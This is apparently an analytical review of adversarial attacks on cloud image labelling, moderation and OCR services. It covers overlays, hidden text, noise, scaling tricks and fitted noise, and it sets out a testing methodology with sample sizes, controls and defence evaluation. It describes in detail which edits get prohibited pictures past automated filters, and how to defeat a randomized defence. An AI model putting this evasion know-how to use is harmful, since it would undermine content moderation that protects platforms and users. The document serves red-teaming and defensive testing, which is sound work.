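Vision-language models sometimes invent text, so a tester also has to send them the unaltered pictures, as Cheng and colleagues did. This check mattered little for OCR.

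It is less clear whether the failure to read shaded or camouflaged words is new. All three studies compared people only with vision-language models, and older, dedicated OCR services might miss the same words. A company that replaces its OCR service with a vision-language model can't conclude from these studies that the change created the problem or that changing back would solve it.

Some defences against hidden text also need rethinking. A contrast threshold needs a box around each word, which a model that only answers questions does not return. The customer could run OCR alongside the model, but the two systems may not read the same words. Showing reviewers the extracted text still reveals words they overlooked. This does not help when the model reports no text, but a reviewer may well see the words in the image.

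Reading a second, reduced copy of the image becomes more informative. Faint lettering disappears from the reduced copy, but shaded text can be missing from the first reading and appear in the second. Software should therefore flag both words that disappear and words that appear. Even then, a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which read the uploads no better at 40 by 40 pixels, may miss the text in both copies.

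## How do these attacks compare with others tried on the same services?

Borkar and Chen's overlays took only two to five queries per picture on average. But researchers had already fooled Google's service with random noise in about three queries in 2017, and a 2022 method needed no more while succeeding far more often than the overlays. The overlay's advantage over computed attacks is that anyone with an image editor can make one. Several other crude edits share this advantage, and some did better in tests.

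The results from before 2025 are now history, because Google, for one, has since replaced its label model.

### Random noise on Google's service

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, added impulse noise to pictures. At a noise density p, each colour value becomes 0 with probability p/2, 255 with probability p/2, and otherwise stays the same. They first recorded the labels for the unaltered picture, then raised the density from 5% in steps of 5 percentage points until the labels were completely different. The service labelled a teapot "biology" at 10% and an airplane "bird" at 20%.

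On 100 everyday photographs, the attack needed an average noise density of 14.25% to succeed, and no photograph needed more than 35%. Since the density rose in steps of 5 points, that works out at an average of 2.85 noisy versions of each photograph sent to the service. The noise is easy to see because red, green and blue change independently, so at a density of 14.25% about 37% of the pixels have at least one altered value. Hosseini and colleagues say people could still recognise the contents, but they don't report testing this with a panel of viewers.

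Attacks on faces needed more noise, an average of 23.8% over 40 photographs. In a picture of printed text with a noise density of 35%, the service found no words, although people could still read them. Hidden text has the opposite effect, because the service reads words that people don't see.

Filtering the noise out before analysis mostly restored the labels. One picture of a gazelle originally got eight labels, including "mammal" and "gazelle". With 10% noise, it got "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower". After filtering, all eight original labels came back, each within one percentage point of its original score.

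### Ordinary edits on five clouds

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested content filters from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba. They gathered 100 pictures each of pornography, violence and politicians, and for each service kept only the pictures that it flagged when unaltered. Borkar and Chen's published procedure has no such step. The step mattered a lot in this test because Azure flagged only 54 of the pornographic pictures and Google flagged only 30 of the violent ones, so the other 70 passed Google's filter without any attack.

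The reported success rate of about 100% belongs to the best of five edits. Impulse noise worked on every picture in all 11 combinations of service and content, at densities raised as far as necessary. For Google's violent pictures, that means 30 out of 30, a result that could still occur if the true rate were about 90%. The other four edits varied more:

| Edit | Success rate across the 11 combinations |
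|---|---|
| Conversion to pure black and white dots | 88–100% |
| Extra brightness | 55–100% |
| Gaussian noise, which shifts values by random amounts | 2–76% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 0–84%, but at most 33% in ten of the 11 |

The first of these is the most worrying for a website because it needs no search for the right setting and no skill beyond using an image editor. Politicians remained easy to recognise in the converted pictures, but pornographic pictures lost much of their visible content.

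Li and colleagues also designed three attacks that used segmentation, in which software marks the pixels belonging to a person or a face. One changed many of those pixels at once, and another searched for the few that lowered the service's score most when changed. The third painted over the whole person in the average background colour, then restored as many pixels as it could while still evading the filter.

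The 27 success rates in the paper's table range from 8% to 100%, and only four are above 90%, although the abstract gives these attacks a success rate of over 90%. The best result came from the search for influential pixels, which fooled Baidu's violence filter on every picture with an average of about 200 queries and 38 changed pixels. The two search-based attacks took a median of 50 to 1,710 queries, depending on the service and the content. The longest successful search took 2,820 queries on Baidu, which would have cost about 48 cents at the prices Li and colleagues list. They paid nothing because the free allowances covered all their experiments.

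### Why a noise filter doesn't remove a patch

Filtering worked less well for Li and colleagues than it had for Hosseini and colleagues. Li's team used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. This cut the success rate of impulse noise to between 7% and 46% on Amazon's and Alibaba's services, but the rate stayed between 61% and 100% on Microsoft's, Baidu's and Google's.

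The results probably differ because Hosseini and colleagues filtered pictures that they had already made to fool an unfiltered service, while the attack in the later test could apparently keep adding noise until the filtered picture fooled the service too. Li and colleagues found almost twice as much noise in pictures that still worked after filtering. Filtering can also help an attack. Gaussian noise fooled Alibaba's pornography detector 3% of the time without the median filter and 42% of the time with it.

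A pale patch should be harder to filter out than noise. An isolated speckle has normal neighbours, so the median filter restores roughly the right value, but in the middle of a patch all the neighbours are pale too. Li's third attack, which began by painting over a large area, supports this, since the median filter lowered its success rate by only about 10%. If Borkar and Chen's tool left many tiny holes in the gun instead of one solid patch, a filter might fill some of them.

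### Noise fitted to other models

Random noise has to be strong to work because it isn't tailored to any model. Attackers can use much fainter noise if they compute it from the gradients of models they have downloaded, but that noise may not work on the cloud service.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, did this with 20 public models at once. They looked for the change δ that makes the weighted sum

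w₁L₁(x + δ) + w₂L₂(x + δ) + … + w₂₀L₂₀(x + δ)

as small as possible, without changing any pixel value by more than 12 out of 255. Each L is small when the model in question gives a wrong label, and the weights w set how much each model counts. The first query uses equal weights. If it fails, the program raises one weight in one version and lowers it in another, sends both pictures, and keeps the version that brings the service closer to an error.

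On 100 pictures that Google's service had labelled correctly, this attack changed the top label 91% of the time, with a 95% interval of 84% to 95%. It took 2.9 queries on average, compared with 8 for an earlier method, TREMBA. Computing each query took about 18 seconds on a gaming graphics card, so an average picture took under a minute.

An attack can change the top label and still have little effect, though. In Google's sample reply, lowering "dog" from 0.97 to 0.85 would put "vertebrate" first and count as a success, but a website that blocks any picture scoring above 0.8 for "dog" would still block this one. Cai and colleagues also point out that their method needs a varied set of models. Many exist for labelling everyday objects, but there may be fewer for other tasks.

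### Altered print and watermarks

In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) made Tesseract, a free OCR program, read printed words as their opposites, such as "hire" as "fire" and "glad" as "sad". They had full access to its model and used its gradients. They tried 120 word pairs in 16 fonts. The attack worked on at least 90% of the words in 14 of the fonts, and its lowest success rate was 79%, for Courier.

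These images didn't fool other OCR programs. One, OCRopus, turns every pixel fully black or white before reading, which destroys nearly all the added noise. For the attack to survive printing and scanning, the change had to be about five times as large, and Tesseract often rejected such noisy images. The results are therefore weak evidence about cloud services, which prepare images in ways outsiders can't see.

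Borkar and Chen's hidden text needed no gradients and worked on a service in use at the time, but it can only add words. If an attacker adds a false amount to an invoice, the OCR can still read the true one. Song and Shmatikov's method makes the OCR program output a different word in place of the visible one.

Pages of print usually have a clean background, so conventional noise looks like dirt. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, disguised the changes as a watermark and report that this worked about as well as the best methods of the time. (Lu Chen is neither of the Chens mentioned earlier.) *FAWA* (2020) describes a similar attack that places a watermark over the character to be misread and assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In both attacks, people can see the change but can take it for an ordinary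 watermark, whereas a white patch across a photograph of a gun is harder to explain.

### Hiding a picture in the pixels that survive shrinking

An image-scaling attack exploits the step in which software shrinks a picture for the model. If the software reduces a picture from 1,196 by 1,196 pixels to 299 by 299 by keeping one pixel from each 4-by-4 block, an attacker can control everything the model receives by changing only the kept pixels, about 6% of the total. A person looking at the full-size picture sees the other 94%, with some odd dots scattered over it.

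In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Qixue Xiao and colleagues reported that such pictures misled image services from Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, even though the companies kept secret how they shrink images. The attack requires a program to compute the dots and a way to work out the size to which the service shrinks images.

Like AlphaDog, this attack shows people and the model different pictures, but compositing doesn't prevent it because the file can be fully opaque. Averaging all 16 pixels in each block would help a lot, since the altered pixel would make up only a sixteenth of the result.

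### Tests since 2025

*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the tests of ordinary edits. It tests simple image transformations against Amazon Rekognition, Google's SafeSearch filter and OpenAI's moderation model, and concludes that the transformations break modern AI-based moderation. It also notes that earlier work on commercial moderation had concentrated on text, which may be why so few tests followed Li's. Nobody appears to have published a retest of the white overlay.

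Researchers have tested computed attacks more often. *DP-TRAE* (2025), which aims to protect private pictures from automatic recognition, reports that its attack misled Baidu's service on 92% of 50 images, judged by the service's top three categories. The 95% interval is 81% to 97%. The attack starts with noise computed on another model, and many pictures fooled the service before the attack had used all its planned queries.

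*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) compares attacks that use no feedback from the service. The labelling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei correctly labelled about 60% of the unaltered pictures on average. Five earlier methods lowered that to between 23% and 36%, so the strongest removed about 62% of the correct answers. Counting every error on the altered pictures as a success, without checking whether the service had labelled the original correctly, would inflate that rate to 77%.

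Hiding the confidence scores would not stop every searching attack, although most depend on them. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the labels, and tests it on Google Cloud Vision, Imagga, Tencent and Baidu. On Tencent's service, the attack improved the success rate by over 44% compared with the strongest rival method and used far fewer queries.

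Other recent evidence consists of examples. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), Google's service labelled one picture with added noise "American lobster", the attacker's chosen label, with a score of 0.89. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports lower scores for the correct label on Google's and Amazon's services, sometimes down to zero. *RAID* (2025) includes a small test of Sightengine's detector for AI-generated images, so the result doesn't carry over to the weapon detector that resisted the overlays.

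### The attacks side by side

The table leaves out Tesseract, which isn't a cloud service, and studies that give no success rate.

| Attack and service | What counted as success | Success rate | Queries per picture | Skill and equipment | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White overlay, Azure and Google, 2021 | Gun missed or mislabelled | 52% and 36% of 50 | 3 to 5 on average | Free image editor | Pale patch |
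| Impulse noise, Google, 2017 (Hosseini and colleagues) | Completely different labels | 100% of 100, at densities up to 35% | About 3 on average | Software that adds noise | Speckle over the whole picture |
| Black and white dots, five clouds, 2019 (Li and colleagues) | Picture no longer flagged | 88–100% | None needed | Image editor | Colour and fine detail lost |
| Segmentation attacks, five clouds, 2019 (Li and colleagues) | Picture no longer flagged | 8–100% | Medians of 50 to 1,710 for the two that search | Programming and a segmentation model | From a few dots to many altered pixels |
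| Fitted noise, Google, 2022 (Cai and colleagues) | Different top label | 91% of 100 | 2.9 on average | Programming, 20 models, graphics card | Faint, at most 12 steps of 255 |
| Fitted noise, Baidu, 2025 (*DP-TRAE*) | Top three categories misled | 92% of 50 | A limited number | Programming and another model | Small noise |

The success rates can't be used to rank the attacks because the image sets and definitions of success differ. Hosseini and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the service returned completely different labels, while Cai and colleagues required only a new top label. The number of possible answers also varies, from dozens of similar labels that could rank first for a butterfly photograph to only a few for a pornography filter.

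The query counts are for an attacker who can see what the service returns, but a website that rejects an upload seldom shows the scores, and it may close the account after several attempts. An attacker who knows which service the website uses can experiment on that service through a separate account. The service's request limits are then hardly an obstacle. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that Microsoft's face service allows 20 free requests a minute, or 10 a second by default for paying customers. Li's longest search would take 2 hours 21 minutes at the free limit and less than 5 minutes at the paid one.

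### Would a real attacker bother with gradients?

For an attacker who needs one particular picture to get through, an overlay that worked on 36% of pictures on Google is less useful than fitted noise at 91%. But an attacker who would accept any picture of a gun can try several. If each had an independent 36% chance, at least one of five would pass 89% of the time. The real chance would be lower for an attacker who didn't first search for a working setting, and similar pictures may all fail together.

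The other reply is that attackers choose methods that take little effort. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group from universities and industry, titled a 2022 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They could not identify anyone who had computed gradients for a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding and cites their argument that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model and without querying it.

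Both of those papers are about detecting intruders in computer networks, where outsiders can't normally query the detector. Cloud vision services sell queries to anyone, so computed attacks are much easier to try there. Still, the camouflaged text that Peng and colleagues found in real uploads supports the same conclusion, since it can be made without fitting noise to a particular model. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that real attackers don't have to make their changes invisible.

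Gradient attacks may be more common than the lack of known cases suggests, because they are harder to notice. A moderator who sees a white patch or a speckled photograph may realise that someone has tampered with it, but successful faint noise isn't visible. Investigators would therefore find crude attacks more often even if both kinds were equally common. The public record of attacks on AI systems doesn't show how often malicious attackers use either kind. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases described as real and finds that in some of them academics had attacked working systems without malice. Every attack in the table was also carried out by academics without malice.

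The difference in the skill required has probably shrunk too. Cai and colleagues published their code, and the models it uses are free to download. Someone who can't program might get an AI coding assistant to set it up. Opening an image editor is still easier, so most people with a single picture to upload are more likely to make crude edits. Someone with thousands of pictures has more reason to automate the work, and once a program is running, adding fitted noise takes little more effort than adding a white patch.

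For an unskilled attacker, the closest alternatives to the overlay are other edits that take a minute by hand. Converting a picture to black and white dots looks more effective on the published figures, with success rates of 88% to 100% in 2019 and no search needed. Nobody has tried both edits on the same pictures and the same service, so part of the difference may come from the filters and pictures Li and colleagues used.

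## How should a service be tested for these weaknesses?

A fair comparison of these attacks would test them all on the same pictures and the same service. A customer or an outside auditor can run this comparison for a few dollars in service fees, although paying people to review the pictures will cost more. The provider's terms may restrict such tests, so the tester should get permission first and use only the customer's own account.

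### Pictures and alterations

The test pictures should resemble those the service handles in use. An online marketplace, for example, could take them from past listings. The tester first sends each picture unaltered and keeps those the service gets right, as *Old Tricks, New Models* did separately for each moderation service it tested. Only those pictures count towards the success rate.

Correct answers need to be defined separately for each service, because the services use different labels. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) sent three sets of photographs to Amazon Rekognition, Google and Azure. The three services' top labels matched for fewer than 5% of the pictures in each set. Two services labelled one photograph "people", while the third labelled it "conversation". For a gun test, the tester should therefore list the acceptable labels before sending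 any altered pictures. The tester should also ignore capitalisation when comparing labels, because two of the services changed theirs during the study.

The tester fixes the position, area and opacity of each patch in advance. Calculating the white overlay with the compositing formula is safer than relying on an online tool, which may define its opacity percentage differently. Flattening each file before saving it prevents the alpha channel from affecting the overlay test. For hidden text, the tester fixes the words, letter sizes and contrast ratios.

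### Controls

Each picture should be tested in several versions. The first five rows of the table apply to every picture of a gun, and the last row uses other pictures.

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, but opened and saved again | Shows whether saving alone changes the answer |
| Partly transparent white patch | Measures the attack |
| Opaque patch of the same area in the same place | Shows whether covering the gun is enough |
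| Whole picture with the same loss of contrast | Shows whether low contrast alone causes misses |
| Transparent patch beside the gun | Shows whether a patch distracts the service without touching the gun |
| Transparent patch on pictures without guns | Measures false alarms |

False alarms are possible. When Cummaudo and colleagues sent one service an image of a single white pixel, it returned labels including "microwave oven", "text" and "sky", with confidence scores from 51% to 95%.

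A hidden-text test also needs a copy of each picture with the same words in black, at the same size and place. If the service can't read the black words either, the letters are too small and their faint colour isn't the problem. Other pictures should have random letters instead of a familiar phrase, or no added text.

### People who don't know the purpose

The viewers shouldn't know what the test is about, and each should see only one version of a picture. The tester mixes in unaltered pictures and pictures without guns, then asks an open question such as "What does this picture show?", because asking whether there is a gun would lead viewers to look for one.

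The tester then keeps only the pictures that meet a rule fixed in advance, such as four out of five viewers naming a weapon. A strong patch will make more pictures unrecognisable than a weak one, so the results should give the number of pictures kept at each strength.

For hidden text, viewers should first do their ordinary task, such as checking a listing, on their usual screen and in their usual time. The tester should ask whether they noticed any writing only after they finish. The test should include a few pictures with plainly visible words to check whether viewers are paying attention. A second group should be told from the start to look for text, to measure how much a deliberate search would find.

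### Separate outcomes

Borkar and Chen counted missed guns and wrong labels together. Recording them separately takes little extra work, and the tester can still add them up later.

| Outcome | What the tester counts |
|---|---|
| Object missed | The service returns no label for the gun |
| Wrong label | The service labels the gun as something else |
| Lower confidence | An accepted label is still there, but with a lower score |
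| Text read | The service returns the added words |
| Text not read | The service returns none of them |
| No result | The service rejects the file or returns an error |

Partly read text needs its own count, since half a name may be harmless while half an amount of money is not.

Bounding boxes make it easier to tell whether a service missed an object or mislabeled it. If a service returns only labels, "camera" might refer to the gun in a picture or to something on the table behind it. A change in the top label can also be ambiguous when labels tie. One of the services that Cummaudo and colleagues tested had ties for the top score on 57% to 82% of the pictures, depending on the set.

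The customer's threshold determines whether lower confidence matters. *Old Tricks, New Models* treated a picture as unsafe for Google if at least one category was rated "likely" or "very likely". A fall from "very likely" to "likely" therefore did not count as a successful attack, but a further step down did. For Amazon, any moderation label made a picture unsafe, so the attack had to remove every label.

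The tester should save the full response, because a customer may later change its threshold or its list of accepted labels. Each record also needs the date, the file sent, its format, the request settings and the model version, if the service gives one.

### A fixed strength or a search

Suppose a tester sends a service 100 pictures of guns, each with a patch at four strengths, and the service misses the gun in 5, 9, 14 and 20 of them. An attacker who gets one try per picture will succeed 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the strength. But the pictures that fail at one strength may not all fail at the next. If 27 pictures fail at least once, an attacker who can try all four strengths will succeed 27% of the time.

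A test that stops at the first success, like Borkar and Chen's, measures only the search rate, which is how often an attacker succeeds when free to try different strengths. The success rates at fixed strengths also show how well the service copes with reflections, fog or faded prints that nobody has adjusted to fool it. If the tester sends every picture at every strength, the results give both the fixed-strength rates and the search rate. The tester should always report the search rate with the number of tries allowed.

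*Old Tricks, New Models* used a variant of the fixed approach for edits of adjustable strength. For each picture, it kept the strongest version whose similarity to the original stayed above a set limit. The strength varied from picture to picture but did not depend on the service's answers. With the limit at 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical, black and white speckles got 45.5% of the flagged pictures past Amazon's filter.

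### How many pictures?

Rearranging the formula for a rough 95% interval gives the number of pictures needed for a margin of error m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The margin of error is widest when the success rate p is 50%. With 50 pictures, the margin is then about 13 or 14 points either way, depending on the method. For a margin of 5 points, the tester needs 385 pictures, rounded up from the formula's 384.2. Halving that margin would take four times as many.

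If a service has no failures on 300 test pictures, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 1%, by the rule of thumb 3/n, where n is the number of pictures. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

These numbers count only the pictures that pass both checks. If the service gets 80% of the originals right and viewers recognise 90% of the altered versions, the tester must start with about 535 pictures to end up with 385.

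The formula also assumes that the pictures are unrelated. Five photographs of the same gun on the same table are likely to succeed or fail together. If pictures come in groups of g, and r is the correlation between results within a group, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (g − 1) × r)

unrelated ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, 385 pictures are worth about 128, and the margin grows from 5 points to almost 9.

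Comparing an attack with its control is easier, because both use the same pictures. Suppose that, out of 385, the service misses the gun in 60 pictures only with the transparent patch and in 35 only with the opaque one. The transparent patch then has a success rate 6.5 points higher. With b = 60 and c = 35, the margin for that difference is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 4.9 points

The transparent patch therefore does better in this example, by somewhere between about 2 and 11 points. Pictures that fail with both patches, or with neither, don't affect the difference.

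The requests themselves are cheap. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) lists Google's price for labelling images as $15 per 10,000 requests. At that price, testing ten versions of 385 pictures would cost about $6.

### Why results expire

Providers can replace a model without changing the product's name or the address customers send pictures to. Cummaudo and colleagues sent the same photographs to three services about every eight days during two periods between April 2018 and March 2019. Most top labels stayed the same, but one service changed them for 16% of the pictures in one set and 6% in another. A developer quoted in *Interpreting Cloud Computer Vision Pain-Points* (2020) said Google's service "suddenly" gave a different response to a picture sent before.

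*HAPI* reports larger changes. The study compared commercial image, speech and text services between 2020 and 2022, and performance changed in more than 60% of 63 combinations of service and dataset. On COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, Microsoft's accuracy at labelling objects rose by about 10% between October 2020 and February 2022. Google's rose by 1%, and that of Everypixel, a smaller service, fell by more than 20%. Borkar and Chen published their results during that period, so the Azure model they tested may have been replaced within a year.

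An average can also hide changes in individual results. *HAPI* reports that IBM's speech service became 4% more accurate on one dataset from 2020 to 2021, although about 21% of its answers had changed. An image service could miss the same number of guns after an update, but in different pictures, so the tester should compare results picture by picture. None of these studies measured attacks, and a model that labels ordinary photographs more accurately may be just as easy to fool.

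### Noticing a new model

Customers can detect changes in a service by repeatedly sending it the same small set of pictures. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020) describes customer software that does this on a schedule and raises an error if labels or scores change by more than a chosen amount. The pictures should come from the customer's own application, so that the errors reflect changes that matter there. Between November 2018 and March 2019, for example, one service's top label changed from "natural foods" to "granny smith" for one picture and from "girl" to "photography" for another.

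The limits on how much scores may change can be tight, because in the 2019 study, when a top label stayed the same from one check to the next, its score moved by no more than about 0.00001. Services may vary more today, so the tester should first send the same pictures twice on the same day to measure the normal variation. A change well beyond that suggests a new model and is a reason to repeat the full test. When a provider announces a change and keeps the old model available for a while, as Google usually does, the customer can test both before switching.

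A repeat may not need all the pictures. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, found that accuracy had changed by more than 1% within a year in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset, covering speech, the mood of texts and facial expressions. They also designed a cheaper way to measure such changes. It sorts the test items into groups by correct answer and difficulty, then sends more items from groups where the service's answers vary. The best number for each group is proportional to its share of the whole set multiplied by

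σ = √(1 − Σ qⱼ²)

where qⱼ is the fraction of items in the group that get answer j. If the service says "gun" for 98% of the clear photographs and "no gun" for the rest, σ is 0.20. If it is split evenly on the blurred ones, σ is 0.71, so a blurred group of the same size should get about 3.6 times as many queries. The method learns these fractions as it goes. In tests on commercial services, it needed up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling for the same accuracy.

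### Repeats of the 2021 tests

A limited search found no repeat of either of Borkar and Chen's experiments on current versions. *Old Tricks, New Models*, from July 2026, comes closest in design, but it includes neither overlays nor hidden text. It tested fixed edits on a sample of 1,000 pornographic pictures, more than the about 665 needed for a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence. The table shows how many of the flagged pictures got through once edited.

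| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Inverted colours | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Red, green and blue swapped | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

Amazon's weakness to inverted colours is far too large to be due to chance. These edits involved no search, so the figures apply to an attacker who gets only one try. The figures can't be used to estimate how the same services would handle a white patch, since even the three edits in the table gave very different results on Amazon.

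### Routine tests for damaged pictures

Testers can use existing software for some of the work. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) describes perceptron-benchmark, an early tool from Baidu that can test both cloud services and models on the user's own computer. It applies 15 kinds of damage to images, including noise, rotation, fog, snow and partial covering, and uses two measures of image similarity to limit the damage.

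Goodman and colleagues' published results are for a local model, Inception, on 50,000 photographs. It labelled 77% of the originals correctly, but only 60% after a change in brightness, 55% after a change in contrast and 20% after blurring. They say that people could still recognise the altered pictures, but they don't report testing this with a panel of viewers.

The tool was meant to be used before a product's release, as part of ordinary software testing. This timing is sensible because developers can then add to the training pictures the kinds of damage that cause most errors. A year before Borkar and Chen's study, the paper also listed "transparentization & overlap" among the edits used in earlier attacks, but it gave no results for it.

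### Testing a defence

Testers should repeat the same test on the service with any defence in place, and also measure the accuracy of the two together on unaltered pictures. Goodman and colleagues recommend blurring as a defence, yet blurring reduced Inception's accuracy more than any other change for which they list a figure. A customer who blurs uploads could block some attacks and still make the service less accurate.

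A defence should be tested with new attack pictures made by someone who knows how it works. Stopping the old pictures isn't enough, because whoever made them didn't know about the defence. If a filter discards text below a contrast ratio of 1.3, an attacker who knows this can use 1.35 and smaller letters. Likewise, someone who knows how AlphaDog's detector compares brightness can look for pictures that pass. Goodman and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Athalye and colleagues of nine published defences. Seven of them worked mainly by making the model's gradients hard to use, and improved attacks could break them.

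In *PuriDefense*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) tested defences that clean a picture before it reaches the model. The attack in the table changes square areas of the picture at random and keeps the changes that help. It changes no pixel value by more than 4 out of 255. The table gives the share of 2,000 photographs that a standard model still labelled correctly.

| Defence | Unaltered | After 200 queries | After 2,500 queries |
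|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 37.6% | 5.2% |
| Smoothing | 68.2% | 28.8% | 2.3% |
| One fixed cleaning network | 67.7% | 34.5% | 5.1% |
| PuriDefense | 66.7% | 65.0% | 59.1% |

Smoothing and the fixed network did not help against this attack. The attacker's queries also pass through the cleaning step, so the attacker can see which changes survive it. PuriDefense divides the picture into patches and cleans each with a randomly chosen network. The same picture can then get different scores, so the attacker can't easily tell whether a better score came from a change to the picture or from the random choice of networks.

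In Guo and colleagues' own table, this kind of cleaning lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by almost 10 points, although they claim it has no effect. They report no attack designed around PuriDefense. An attacker who knew about the random choice could send each picture 16 times and average the scores, which would cut the random variation to a quarter. That would take 16 times as many queries, so the defence might still make attacks harder without preventing them. The cleaning networks learned from pictures with faint computed noise, so there is little reason to expect them to restore a gun under a white patch.

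Guo and colleagues also tried the defence on Google's service by cleaning pictures before sending them. The attack counted as successful if "dog" disappeared from the top five labels for a photograph of a dog. Within 2,500 queries, the attack fooled the undefended service with an almost imperceptible change, but it found no change that subtle with the defence in place.

The trial used only that one photograph, so it shows how to test a defence but can't give a success rate. Cost may partly explain why it didn't use more. Repeating it on 385 photographs, with and without the defence, could take 1.9 million requests, or about $2,900 at the 2022 price.

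## Why do low-skill attacks matter where errors are costly?

The published tests measured what a service returned for a picture. Whether a wrong answer does damage depends on who supplies the picture and what else would catch the mistake. Far more people can try an attack that needs only an image editor, so a system that relies on the service alone is more exposed than the success rate for a single picture suggests.

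### The uses that the papers name

Borkar and Chen name weapon filters, cheque scanners and blind peer review as possible targets. Xia and Chen add medical images and road signs. The table describes typical arrangements for each.

| Use | Who controls the file | Who could gain | Who sees the picture | What else could catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon filter on a website | The uploader | A seller, or someone spreading violent pictures | Often nobody until it is public | Complaints from users, the text of the listing |
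| Weapon detection on a security camera | The camera's owner | Someone carrying a gun | Guards, if they are watching | Guards, metal detectors |
| Cheque processing | The depositor, or the bank's own app | The depositor | A clerk, for some cheques | The payer's records |
| Blind peer review | The authors | The authors | Editors and reviewers | A check of the figures before review |
| X-ray taken and read in a hospital | The hospital | Hardly any outsider | A doctor | The original scan, an examination |
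| X-ray sent in with an insurance claim | The claimant | The claimant | Perhaps an insurer's doctor | The hospital's own copy |
| Road-sign recognition in a car | The car's own camera system | A vandal | The driver | Map data, the driver |

The website filter comes closest to the conditions of the 2021 experiment. The uploader can edit the file freely and wants the filter to fail to detect the gun, and the picture may appear before anyone has looked at it. Borkar and Chen also mention weapon detection for "high-stakes applications", which could include a camera at a station entrance. Their experiment is weak evidence about that case, because someone walking past a camera can't edit its pictures. A gunman could at most cover the weapon with something translucent, which would hide it less well than a coat.

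Borkar and Chen suggest that an attacker could hide a false amount or name on a cheque. They tested "Hello World" on ordinary photographs, not on a cheque scanner. Even if the scanner read the hidden text, it would have to choose the false amount over the true one, which is still on the cheque, usually in both figures and words. If the bank's app takes the photograph itself, the attacker has to print the faint text on paper, and the camera may not capture a difference of 10 brightness steps. A bank that accepts ready-made image files is easier to attack.

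In the blind-review scenario, an author hides a name in a figure, but the reviewer learns it only by running the figure through OCR. A reviewer curious enough to do that could search for the paper's title instead. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* has a category for attacks that would not give a real attacker what they want even if they worked, and this scenario fits it. Hidden names would matter more if a journal's software automatically extracted text from figures and showed it to reviewers.

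In Xia and Chen's medical example, Google's chatbot Bard reported a clear dislocation in a picture that people saw as an X-ray of a healthy hand. The failure happened on a real service, but Bard was a general chatbot, not a diagnostic product, and no doctor or insurer was involved. To attack a hospital this way, an outsider would first have to get an altered file into its image archive. Insurance fraud is more plausible because the claimant supplies the file and profits from the error, though an insurer can prevent this by asking the hospital for the scan.

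The road-sign example is the furthest from a working attack. ChatGPT read a speed limit of 75 miles per hour in an image file where people saw 20. A car's camera produces opaque pixels, so an outsider has no alpha channel to edit. Someone who could insert files into the car's software would have more direct ways to cause a crash. If the developer collects training images for the car's model from the internet, outsiders could plant such files among them, but many other things would have to happen before a planted file led to an accident.

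### Documented misuse

Advertisers of pornography were altering pictures to evade automatic filters years before Borkar and Chen's paper. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched 4,042,698 pictures collected between March and August 2018 from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. Their software found 4,353 sexually explicit pictures that carried contact details or a QR code and got past at least one of four detectors: Google's Cloud Vision, Baidu's and Clarifai's services, and an open model from Yahoo. Both platforms prohibit such pictures.

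| Alteration | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick wall | 132 | 3.0% |
| Semi-transparent layers | 46 | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many pictures combined several alterations. In the last group, the advertisers had usually faded the picture and laid it over another one, a method similar but not identical to the 2021 overlays. In their slides, Yuan and colleagues also list a "transparent box" among the typical parts of these advertisements, though it may just have been a backing for the text.

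Yuan and colleagues then looked for pictures with almost imperceptible changes that fooled all four detectors, and found none. This is better evidence that real attackers prefer crude edits than a lack of reported cases would be, because moderators notice crude edits more easily. The software used here selected pictures by their content, without looking for visible damage. It could still have missed pictures with faint noise that fooled the software too.

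One advertisement showed different content in Firefox and Chrome because one browser displayed it on a white background and the other on a black one. So someone was already using transparency in 2018 to show two viewers different pictures, seven years before Xia and Chen presented AlphaDog. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether the advertisement was meant to fool a detector.

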